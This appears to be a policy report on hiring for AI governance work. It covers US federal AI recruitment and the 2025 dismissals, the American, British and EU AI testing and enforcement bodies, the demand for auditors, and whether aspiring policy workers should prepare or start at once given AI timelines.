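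| Route into government | Change in AI applications | AI hires, 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Planned hires, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service (senior technologists) | +2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows (senior advisers, one year) | +604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps (early-career, two years and then a permanent job) | +176% | 0 | 52 |
| Direct hiring by agencies | About +200% | More than 150 | Not given |

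Applications far outnumbered places. The two fellowships received more than 2,500 applications for AI work in the two weeks after the order, and planned to hire 86 people for such work in 2024. Those two weeks alone brought about 29 applications per place. The Digital Service attracted 507 applicants with relevant expertise and expected to hire eight more people. The Task Force calls the fellowships' applicants strong, but it was reporting to the president on its own programme and does not say how many met the standard.

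Agencies could also hire quickly when they had jobs to offer. At a recruitment fair in autumn 2023, 32 agencies advertised about 100 technology jobs to 4,500 people, and the fair led to more than 100 hires. At such fairs, agencies held individual screening calls, and some made tentative offers on the spot. This process was very different from the eight-month, eight-stage search described earlier. The Task Force does not report how well the recruits performed.

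New hiring rules helped too. The government's personnel office let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for certain AI jobs. Agencies used this power for about 30% of the AI vacancies advertised after the order. It covered computer scientists, data scientists and several similar occupations, as well as management and programme analysts, but not lawyers or civil rights specialists, whom the government also wanted to hire. Under a separate rule, agencies could hire other temporary staff for up to four years.

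The Task Force gives no figures for how long hiring took or how many people declined an offer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that agencies had met all 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements that it checked. But these included steps such as setting up the Task Force, so meeting them all shows little about whether agencies had enough staff.

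The clearest shortage was of posts. Agencies other than the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 people by September 2025 but said they needed over 350 more, so they had planned posts for only about six in ten of the people they needed. The Task Force's first recommendation was for Congress to provide more money. It also surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI systems. Without these, an agency can't make full use of even a very good new engineer.

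Hiring may already have been slowing before the change of president. The White House reported 250 hires by October 2024, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. If both counts use the same definition, the government hired about 34 people a month until the end of March 2024 and about 13 a month over the next six months. The plan for the following 13 months required about 38 a month.

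### The dismissals of 2025 and the Tech Force

In February 2025 the new administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. Most probationary employees are recent recruits, and they have less protection against dismissal than other civil servants. The people hired in a recent recruitment drive are therefore the easiest for a new administration to remove.

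Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the planned cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute, but the actual cuts were much smaller. Axios (2025) found that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees in early March, about 15% of the planned number. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that subsidise chip manufacturing, and none were technical staff. Another round of dismissals followed that autumn, during a government shutdown. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that it affected NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, but a judge temporarily blocked it.

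Dismissals were only one of the ways people left. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports in *Building talent and institutional readiness* (2026) that the government recruited about 200 AI experts from the private sector in 2024, and that many of them left in 2025 because of downsizing led by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). She does not say how many. The Week's *Trump wants to build out AI with a new ‘Tech Force’* adds that DOGE cut senior technologists from the Digital Service and eliminated 18F, a team of nearly 100 people who built software for other agencies. It also quotes the New York Times as saying that the number of technology workers who left that year was unknown.

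Without that number, we cannot calculate what share of the 2023–24 recruits stayed. But many of these people accepted government jobs and left only after the government began shrinking its workforce, which suggests that their departures had more to do with the employer than with difficulty finding people willing to serve.

The administration soon wanted technologists again. *Trump team plans 'US Tech Force'* (Bogardus, 2025) reported that the director of the federal personnel office wrote to agencies in December 2025 about building an AI workforce. The Tech Force was supposed to recruit 1,000 engineers, four times the AI hires the previous administration had reported by October 2024. It offered technical training and contact with senior managers at technology companies. One sceptic quoted by The Week thought it was probably an attempt to replace the senior people DOGE had fired. If so, much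 of the recruitment would only replace lost staff. It would also do little for AI governance if nearly all the recruits built software.

Ray wants the Tech Force to guarantee sustained employment and offer a path for mid-career people, because the departures damaged trust in government careers. She also mentions older obstacles: slow hiring, salary limits and rigid qualification rules. A larger budget alone can't remove these, since an agency still has to follow the same rules.

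### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a closer match for AI governance, although most of its staff are technical. It evaluates advanced models, develops voluntary standards and advises the rest of the government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the conversion in 2025. The centre's work shifted towards national security and foreign AI systems, but it continued to test models.

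CAISI kept some very able people. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of the field's other employers.) His presence shows that a government post can attract someone who could earn more at a leading AI company.

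The centre has had much more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, then wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to explain the turnover. Khanna (2026) noted that the director of NIST was by then also running the centre.

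Burns's removal is particularly bad for recruitment because people learn to evaluate the most advanced models largely by working at the companies that build them. If a job at the wrong company can disqualify a candidate, the government loses some of the few people with the experience it wants, and higher pay will not bring them back.

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's earlier page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to get involved through federal jobs, guest research and collaborations with nonprofits. By the end of September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, though one still took research associates twice a year through a National Academies programme. NIST doesn't say why there were no vacancies, but the cause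 could be the budget, the lack of a director or both.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later the centre still had no permanent head and had lost other staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people hope closer ties to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. Others worry that its findings will become political, which could put off experts who value their independence.

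### How many people the money would pay for

The centre's budget was about $15 million in 2026, including $10 million from Congress and part of a temporary loan from a government technology fund. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its duties and up to $84 million for all of them.

IFP's assumptions also give a rough idea of how many people each budget could support. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington, and a total cost of about $350,000 per employee. It adds 10% for overheads, then 18% of that sum for contractors and computing power. Each employee therefore requires a budget of about $350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000.

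| Annual budget | What it represents | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress in 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Limit in a House bill | 44 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the centre's duties | 185 |

These are not official staff numbers. IFP assumes the same salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for the most senior researchers. The centre would need special arrangements to pay those researchers above the normal limit.

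Congress would find it hard to reach the last row quickly, even if most members wanted to. Transformer reports that supporters of a bill on the centre tried to authorise closer to $100 million, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. Here the number of posts depends on a committee's spending limit, regardless of how many good candidates apply.

If the centre did get $84 million, supervision might become the next limit. In the more optimistic version of the earlier training model, a field could grow at most 1.8-fold every two years. At that rate, a staff of 33 would take about six years to pass 185. The administration's request for 2027 would increase the staff to 59, about the limit for two years of growth.

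### How Britain's institute grew

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a government can grow a team faster than the model allows. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. If the American centre employs about 33 people, AISI employs at least 100. The government set it up in 2023, less than three years earlier. To reach 100 people in that time at the model's rate of 1.8-fold growth every two years, AISI would have had to start with about 40.

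The institute probably grew so fast because it hired experienced people. Jade Leung, who reviewed Flynn's draft in 2017, is now its chief technology officer and also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute could draw on the AI safety field and the civil service, so it did not have to train every supervisor itself.

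AISI's pay allowance and visa sponsorship probably also helped, but both are mainly for technical staff. The institute's rapid growth is therefore good evidence that the British government could recruit engineers and researchers, but weaker evidence that it could recruit for policy work. McAleese attributed only 25 FTEs of non-technical AI safety work to the institute, which would be a quarter of a staff of 100.

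Money accounts for much of the difference between the two countries, but not all of it is spent on posts. AISI has less than six times the funding and more than three times the staff, so it has somewhat under twice as much money per employee. The extra money could go towards higher pay, computing power or research grants.

ABC News puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British budget is almost six times the American one. The ratios differ because the first uses the American centre's $10 million budget without the loan, and the second uses the $15 million total with it. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million, which is also about what IFP thinks the American centre needs.

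The two bodies differ in influence as well. Transformer reports that the American centre had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models, even though it appears to have tested one of them days earlier. No company or federal agency is legally required to follow the centre's advice. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it works closely with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published vulnerabilities it found in their models. Filling a post may achieve little if nobody with authority uses the work.

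### The EU gained powers before it gained staff

Unlike the other two, the European AI Office has enforcement powers, and since August 2026 it has been able to use them to apply the AI Act's rules to developers of general-purpose AI models. But the European Commission did not expect to hire the roughly 40 contract staff mentioned earlier until 2027, some months after those powers took effect.

McAleese's rough estimate for the office was 50 FTEs, so 40 recruits would increase its staff by about 80%. This would be manageable if all 50 employees could help train them, but if only ten had enough experience, each would have to supervise four newcomers while also working on the first enforcement cases. Recruits who have already enforced competition or product safety law would reduce this burden.

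The six-year limit on these contracts creates a different problem, because someone who joins in January 2027 must find another post by January 2033. If the office hires most of its contract staff at the same time and they all stay for the full term, it will lose them at about the same time. Recruiting some of them each year would avoid this and make training easier.

The table compares the three employers in late 2026.

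| | American centre | British institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for technical experts | Normal limit of about $195,000, with special arrangements above it | Civil service salary plus an allowance | Commission's scale for contract staff |
| Recruitment | No team hiring at the end of September | Technical staff from almost any country | About 40 contract staff planned for 2027 |
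| Power over developers | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | No direct regulatory powers | Can enforce the AI Act |
| Main risk to continuity | Changes of policy and of director | Dependence on continued government support | Contracts that end after six years at most |

Hiring is hardest to plan in the United States, because the same administration may remove a director, stop recruiting and ask for a larger budget within one year. Britain's institute has already survived a change of governing party, in July 2024. Many employees of the European office don't have secure jobs, but its work is probably the most secure of the three, because member states and the European Parliament would have to amend a law to abolish its duties.

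### Who will do the work that new laws create?

American states are also creating work. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, and New York will require developers to register. An official with no background in AI can keep the register, check that forms are complete and chase late ones, but an auditor has to judge whether a company's safety tests support its claims.

The number of auditors needed depends on the schedule as well as the number of companies. Suppose eight developers each need one audit a year, and each audit takes five people three months. That is 120 person-months of work, enough for ten full-time auditors if the audits are spread evenly. If all eight are due in the same quarter, the work needs 40 people at once, and all of them will need other work for the rest of the year.

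The people best able to do this already work for AI companies, the government institutes or the small organisations that test models. An employee who moves from a developer to an auditing firm brings useful knowledge but may have to avoid auditing her former employer. If new firms recruit mainly from the government institutes, they could leave those institutes short of staff. Creating the new third-party auditors Muehlhauser wants therefore depends partly on finding founders who can train people from neighbouring professions, such as financial auditing and cybersecurity testing.

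Illinois has left time to train auditors. 80,000 Hours' survey suggested one to three years of experience for AI policy. If that is also enough for auditing, people who start training in 2026 or 2027 could be ready for the early audits. But firms may be reluctant to hire them before there are any customers.

A proposed federal law could create still more demand for staff. The draft Great American AI Act, as described by Transformer, would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The American testing centre would license and oversee the auditing firms. It would then need staff to judge auditors as well as models, but it is not currently recruiting for either task.

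By contrast, a voluntary agreement may create no public posts. In September 2026, leading AI companies made an agreement with President Trump to police themselves, but ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

States have less to offer technical staff than the federal government does. Soto and Downing (2026), in *New Jersey, Virginia Can Lead the Nation By Building ‘AI Resilience Cohorts’*, give starting salaries for early-career technology workers of about $54,000 to $62,000 in New Jersey and from about $44,000 in Virginia. They also describe slow hiring and outdated job classifications as obstacles. Their subject is states' own use of AI, not audits of advanced models, but a state office that enforced an audit law would have similar pay scales.

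Under the proposal, each state would place six early-career technologists in its agencies for ten months, at a total cost of about $450,000. States could hire them as contractors or temporary employees, which would avoid much of the delay. This seems reasonable for software or procurement work. It is less suitable for enforcing an annual audit rule, because everyone would leave before the next year's audits unless the state made some of the placements permanent.

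Interest in such work has continued after the cuts of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Soto and Downing's proposal, received 3,700 applications for its 2026 AI safety fellowships. This suggests that states would have people to choose from, though it doesn't show how many applicants could audit a model.

### Policy and governance jobs at AI companies

AI companies can usually raise salaries and create posts without waiting for a legislature. Like other employers in the field, some of their governance teams wanted policy developers in 2023, but for the company's own policies. A policy developer might work out which tests a model should pass before release and who inside the company could delay the release. The teams also wanted people to build agreement among colleagues and explain the reasons for a policy, which required tact, professionalism and a good understanding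 of how the company makes decisions.

Outsiders can prepare for some of this work, and someone from a think tank may know more about a proposed regulation than anyone at the company. But it is much harder to learn from outside which manager can delay a release. Jobs that depend on this internal knowledge probably favour existing employees, as Penrose's theory would predict.

In its interviews, MATS Research found that leading AI companies separate safety research from "implementation", meaning building safety measures into products. This is engineering work and has little to do with policy implementation. The measures have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The companies strongly prefer existing employees for these jobs and fill them largely with engineers who already know their systems, because people can't study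 the work from outside and usually need years of industry experience.

Former fellows are therefore at a disadvantage for these jobs, even at well-funded companies. They have a better chance of a research job if they specialise in an area such as evaluating language models, or are strongly committed to the company's mission. MATS reports no such pattern in policy jobs, though it conducted few governance interviews and may have missed it.

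MATS reports that headcount rules kept some larger organisations from hiring, but it does not say whether these were AI companies. Such rules typically give each department a fixed number of posts, so a governance team with the money and managers for another employee may still have to wait for someone to leave.

### Do companies take people from governments and think tanks?

The Task Force acknowledged that the government cannot match private pay for technical roles, and IFP thinks the American centre would have to exceed the normal federal salary limit to compete for senior researchers. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* adds that federal hiring rules make it difficult to recruit leading technical staff quickly and to keep them. A company can make an attractive offer while an agency is still processing an application.

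The evidence that this happens in AI governance is mostly from individual careers, and people have moved in both directions. OpenAI's new head of Strategic Futures came from a think tank, but Miles Brundage left OpenAI to do independent policy work. Christiano and Burns both worked at AI companies before joining the American centre. None of these cases shows that pay was the main reason for the move, and people who leave a famous company for the government attract more attention than policy analysts who move the other way.

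Pay is also a poor explanation for the largest known departure of American government AI staff, in 2025, which Ray attributes to downsizing. The prospect of a better-paid job may have made leaving easier, but those recruits had come from the private sector and presumably knew what they were giving up.

The public sector may still benefit when people leave for companies. Ray cites CyberCorps, a US programme that has trained more than 5,000 people in cybersecurity since 2002. Its graduates start in government, and those who later move to companies take an understanding of how government works. She recommends a similar programme for AI, in which the government would pay for a graduate degree in return for at least two years of service, so that it would benefit from graduates' work before companies could hire them away.

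Governments and think tanks could find out how much pay matters by recording where people go when they leave, what they will earn there and whether they would have stayed for a smaller raise. If most go to AI companies and cite pay, an allowance like the British one makes sense. If most go to other public bodies because their contracts have ended, longer contracts would do more to keep staff.

### Which limits remain once there is money?

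Money helped American agencies create posts for technologists, and the agencies filled many of them. This supports the view that a shortage of posts had been limiting recruitment, at least for that group. Britain's institute also supports it, since it grew quickly when it had a large budget and could pay technical staff more than the usual rate. But we can't learn much from either case about policy analysts, because their salaries and hiring rules usually stayed the same.

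Posts also produce much less work if people soon leave them. Suppose an agency fills 100 posts, cannot replace anyone who leaves, and keeps 90% of its remaining recruits each year. Over four years it gets 100 + 90 + 81 + 73 = 344 years of work. If it keeps only half of them each year, it gets 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 ≈ 188. It would then have to fill 183 posts to get 344 years of work, and its supervisors would have to train 83 more people.

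A government can therefore get nearly twice the work from the same posts by keeping the people it recruits. Longer contracts and protection from sudden dismissal cost little compared with hiring 83 more experts. However, they require political agreement that lasts beyond a single budget, and American evidence suggests that this is harder to get than applicants.

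## Should people without a post wait or start anyway?

Even when governments and companies hire quickly, most applicants do not get a post. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn advised them to prepare by going to graduate school, building career capital and seeking positions of influence, especially in the US federal government. Once researchers had worked out what governments should do, these people could put it into practice. Flynn thought there might be very little time to act, which would make people who could move at short notice extremely valuable.

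### Preparing as an option

Following Flynn's advice is like buying a financial option, which is a right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. An option costs money and may expire unused. Similarly, people spend years training for a chance to act that may never come. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the chance is to come, how long they have to wait, and whether anyone can still find and use them when it does.

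Suppose there is a 60% chance that the moment comes, and that it would come in six years. Each year, a tenth of those still preparing lose interest or take on commitments that stop them from moving. Of those who remain, three in ten find a suitable post. The chance that preparing leads to a post is then 0.6 × 0.9⁶ × 0.3 ≈ 10%. Someone who could start useful work today should therefore prepare instead only if the post would make them about ten times as useful. Someone who has no way to start gives up much less by preparing.

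The chance of finding a post is probably the easiest of these numbers to improve. If six in ten found one, preparing would be worth twice as much. This may be why Flynn urged readers to attend effective altruist meet-ups, even inconvenient ones, and to stay in close touch with the community. But that is much easier for a student in Oxford than for an official in a provincial capital.

Flynn also recommended trying for influential government jobs even when the odds were poor. This advice can be good for the field and still disappoint most of the people who follow it. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of reaching a senior post, about five will reach one, and the other 95 will need to find their careers satisfying for other reasons.

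### The case against waiting

In the fullest reply, klevanoff, who claimed to have an inside view of policymaking, argued that waiting can do direct harm, as when people died before governments introduced sanitary standards. The less careful people who gain influence in the meantime also build contacts and a reputation, which give them more say over the next decision even if their first policy is easy to reverse.

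When klevanoff wrote this in 2017, China had already published a national AI strategy, and the Center for a New American Security had an AI programme and was hiring. Governments were going to make AI policy whether or not careful researchers advised them.

Early entrants can also influence how officials think about the subject. An official who first hears about AI as a safety problem may treat it differently from one who first hears about it as a source of military advantage. When a proposal becomes public early, critics have years to find its faults before a government adopts it. The reversible mistakes that klevanoff thought people could learn from also do less damage early on.

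The prediction that AI would not stay neglected was right. Early framing may not last, though, since the American testing centre began as a safety institute and a new administration turned it towards national security. Most of these advantages also go to people officials already listen to. A think tank can influence how ministry officials see AI, but a graduate without a post probably can't. For her, klevanoff's argument is mainly a reason to take a policy job sooner.

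### Working on smaller questions first

A commenter called WillPearson, replying to klevanoff, suggested a middle course. Politicians in 2017 were preparing for job losses from existing kinds of AI and assumed that general AI was more than 20 years away. WillPearson thought people who cared about general AI should work on these nearer problems first, while making it clear that bigger ones would follow. This work would build their reputations in government, and they could stay in contact with strategy researchers until there was something definite to recommend.

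This strengthens the case for waiting because people earn a salary and do useful work in the meantime. Their experience is valuable even if the moment never comes. The European AI Office now accepts experience in competition law when hiring, which offers some support for the idea.

People who take a job in another field while they wait can get stuck there. After eight years in pensions policy, an official may be close to a promotion but know very little about AI. A job in data protection or software procurement would keep her nearer to the subject.

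### What happened to people who prepared

Flynn told people to wait until the strategic direction was clear, but governments started hiring before then. The employers Clarke interviewed said that by 2023, chances to get useful policies adopted had become more frequent. Anyone who followed Flynn's advice literally would have missed those chances.

Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, also reports a large rise in demand. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord did not know what the term meant. Ord says the field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments are eager to consult or employ them.

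There are few documented cases of people who prepared and later found a place. In an interview with Qureshi in May 2026, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours described Jess Whittlestone's career. She studied philosophy at Oxford, then worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team before moving into AI ethics and policy. She later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her career is closer to the middle course than to waiting, because she was doing policy work all along.

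Todd also says that people who answered a call from 80,000 Hours to work on AI in 2015 or 2016 are now often in senior positions at nonprofits, in safety research or in government. He gives no numbers, and an organisation that advises on careers is more likely to hear from people whose careers went well. The people he describes started work on AI when they heard the call. So did Flynn, who flew from the United States at four days' notice to be an office manager at the Future of Humanity Institute on a three-week contract.

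*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a software developer in Canada who prepared much as Flynn had recommended but did not find a job. The developer had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and took a master's programme that many people in Canadian AI policy had been through. They wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for AI crises, did a government internship, and sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks. They then applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, including some advertised only internally, and for any openings they found at organisations affiliated with the International AI Safety Report. They did not get a single interview, and gave up about a year after the internship ended.

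The developer blames a shortage of Canadian jobs and their own lack of policy experience. One application form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on, and they had no good answer. Officials and researchers had kept telling them how qualified they sounded, but such encouragement seems a poor guide to what employers will accept. The developer does not expect to regret the attempt and enjoyed being good at something again.

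The unsuccessful applicant who wrote *After one year of applying for EA jobs* in 2019 would have looked for other ways to do good sooner if they had known how competitive the jobs were. But a newcomer can't work out her own chances from these two cases or Whittlestone's. She would need data on a whole group of people who took Flynn's advice, including those who quietly moved on to other things, and nobody seems to have collected it.

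### How forecasts of AI change the answer

Long training is less attractive if advanced AI may arrive before it ends. Ord's article gives his own forecast and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. The table uses both forecasts to estimate the chance that advanced AI arrives before someone starting training in autumn 2026 is ready.

| Preparation | Ready in | Chance of being too late (Kokotajlo) | Chance of being too late (Ord) |
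|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree or junior post, two years | 2028 | Up to 28% | Under 10% |
| Doctorate, five years | 2031 | 50 to 63% | About 20% |
| Rise through a ministry, ten years | 2036 | About 76% | Under 50% |

Kokotajlo's forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas Ord's is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. Some people may still do useful governance work after either kind of AI arrives, though Ord expects serious disruption to plans that mature so late.

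Ten years of training can still be the better choice if it makes someone much more useful. Todd suggests that an official who has worked their way up to a really influential position might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Suppose the figure is 10 and one in five of those who try reach such a position. Kokotajlo's forecast leaves a 24% chance of being in time, so the expected result is 10 × 0.2 × 0.24 ≈ 0.5 times what the graduate could do now. If Ord's forecast leaves a 60% chance, the result is 1.2 times. With a figure of 100, training has the higher expected result on both forecasts, so how much senior officials can do matters as much as the date. The calculation leaves out anything the official achieves during the ten years.

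Some people argue that everyone should act as if AI will arrive soon, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's work would matter most. Todd replies that many young people can do little in the next few years, so they should plan for AI to arrive slightly later. They can help more as they train, but each extra person adds less as more people join the field.

For example, suppose each year of delay makes the same contribution worth 20% less. Another year of training is then worthwhile only if it makes someone at least 25% more useful, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A graduate in her first policy job may well improve that fast, but a deputy director with fifteen years' experience probably won't, so she has more reason to move now. Todd likewise advises younger people to generally plan for a somewhat later date than established ones.

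In 2025, 80,000 Hours suggested that people consider work that would pay off sooner. Ord worries that people already concerned about AI may be focusing too much on such work. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, although he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that he could not rule it out within nine months. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

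The shortage of experienced supervisors strengthens the case for long training, but newcomers need a junior job to begin that training, and employers expect to offer fewer junior jobs.

Ord also points out that by 2035 there may be different leading AI companies and core technologies, and a very different political order, which affects what is worth learning now. Knowing how a legislature amends a bill will probably stay useful longer than knowing which senator's adviser currently cares about AI. Someone who expects to have only three years may reasonably choose to get to know the adviser instead.

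### Independent research, part-time work and ordinary jobs

Todd advises people to try to enter the field quickly and then reassess. He recommends a short course, conversations with people at relevant organisations, a portfolio project, and applications to jobs and fellowships. He says some people have changed careers this way within months. He acknowledges that many of the jobs are very competitive, and advises those who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill in government, a startup or another cause. This is fairly close to Flynn's advice, except that people apply for jobs before they prepare and again soon afterwards.

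Independent research, which Flynn encouraged, is one way to start without an employer. It requires little besides time, and a good paper gives a recruiter something to judge. But a beginner working alone may misunderstand how an agency works and have nobody to correct her. She can also struggle to find out what employers want to see. One experienced product specialist in *New talent is coming to AI safety* heard that they should show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what sort of project would count.

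The Canadian developer's summaries seem like a more promising kind of independent work, because an official had asked around for safety research and could use them immediately. A newcomer who finds one reader who needs the work gets feedback and may do some good even if no job follows.

Part-time work lets people keep their salaries while they find out whether they like the subject, but it can still be draining. Most of the professionals interviewed for the same study had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and other efforts to enter AI safety, and one had built evaluation tools unpaid at night and on weekends. Another offered to volunteer but found even that hard to arrange. Volunteers need someone to explain the work and check it, so they compete with paid newcomers for supervisors' time.

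People can avoid this problem by contributing in ways that need no supervisor. Todd suggests donating, explaining the risks to others and building political support for action. To show what money could do, he says METR, which tests AI models, wanted to pursue about 30 projects but had enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. METR's work is technical, but a well-paid lawyer might likewise help a policy group more by paying part of an analyst's salary than by volunteering two evenings a week.

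People without a post could also take a junior operations job at an organisation in the field. Flynn thought this was a good way to learn about AI strategy and meet people before graduate school. One of his reviewers warned against taking such a job in the hope of moving straight into research, because a team of overqualified assistants waiting for other jobs can become unhappy. Flynn thought the warning was probably right, though he had started as an office manager himself.

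For many people, an ordinary job in government or law is the best alternative. It provides pay and supervision and teaches the institutional knowledge that AI governance employers say they can't find. An adviser answering questions under *Your goal isn't really to get a job* says that people early in policy careers should first build career capital and earn trust for good work. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, lists the US Department of Energy among the places where he gained his experience, alongside two universities and OpenAI.

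Such a job would also have let the Canadian developer answer the question about experience, though they might have had to look for it outside technology policy. The main drawback is that an official may need several years to learn how decisions are really made. Someone who thinks AI could transform the world by 2029 may not want to spend those years on water regulation. She could look for a post in cybersecurity, export controls or government purchasing, where she would learn the same procedures and might have to deal with AI within the year.
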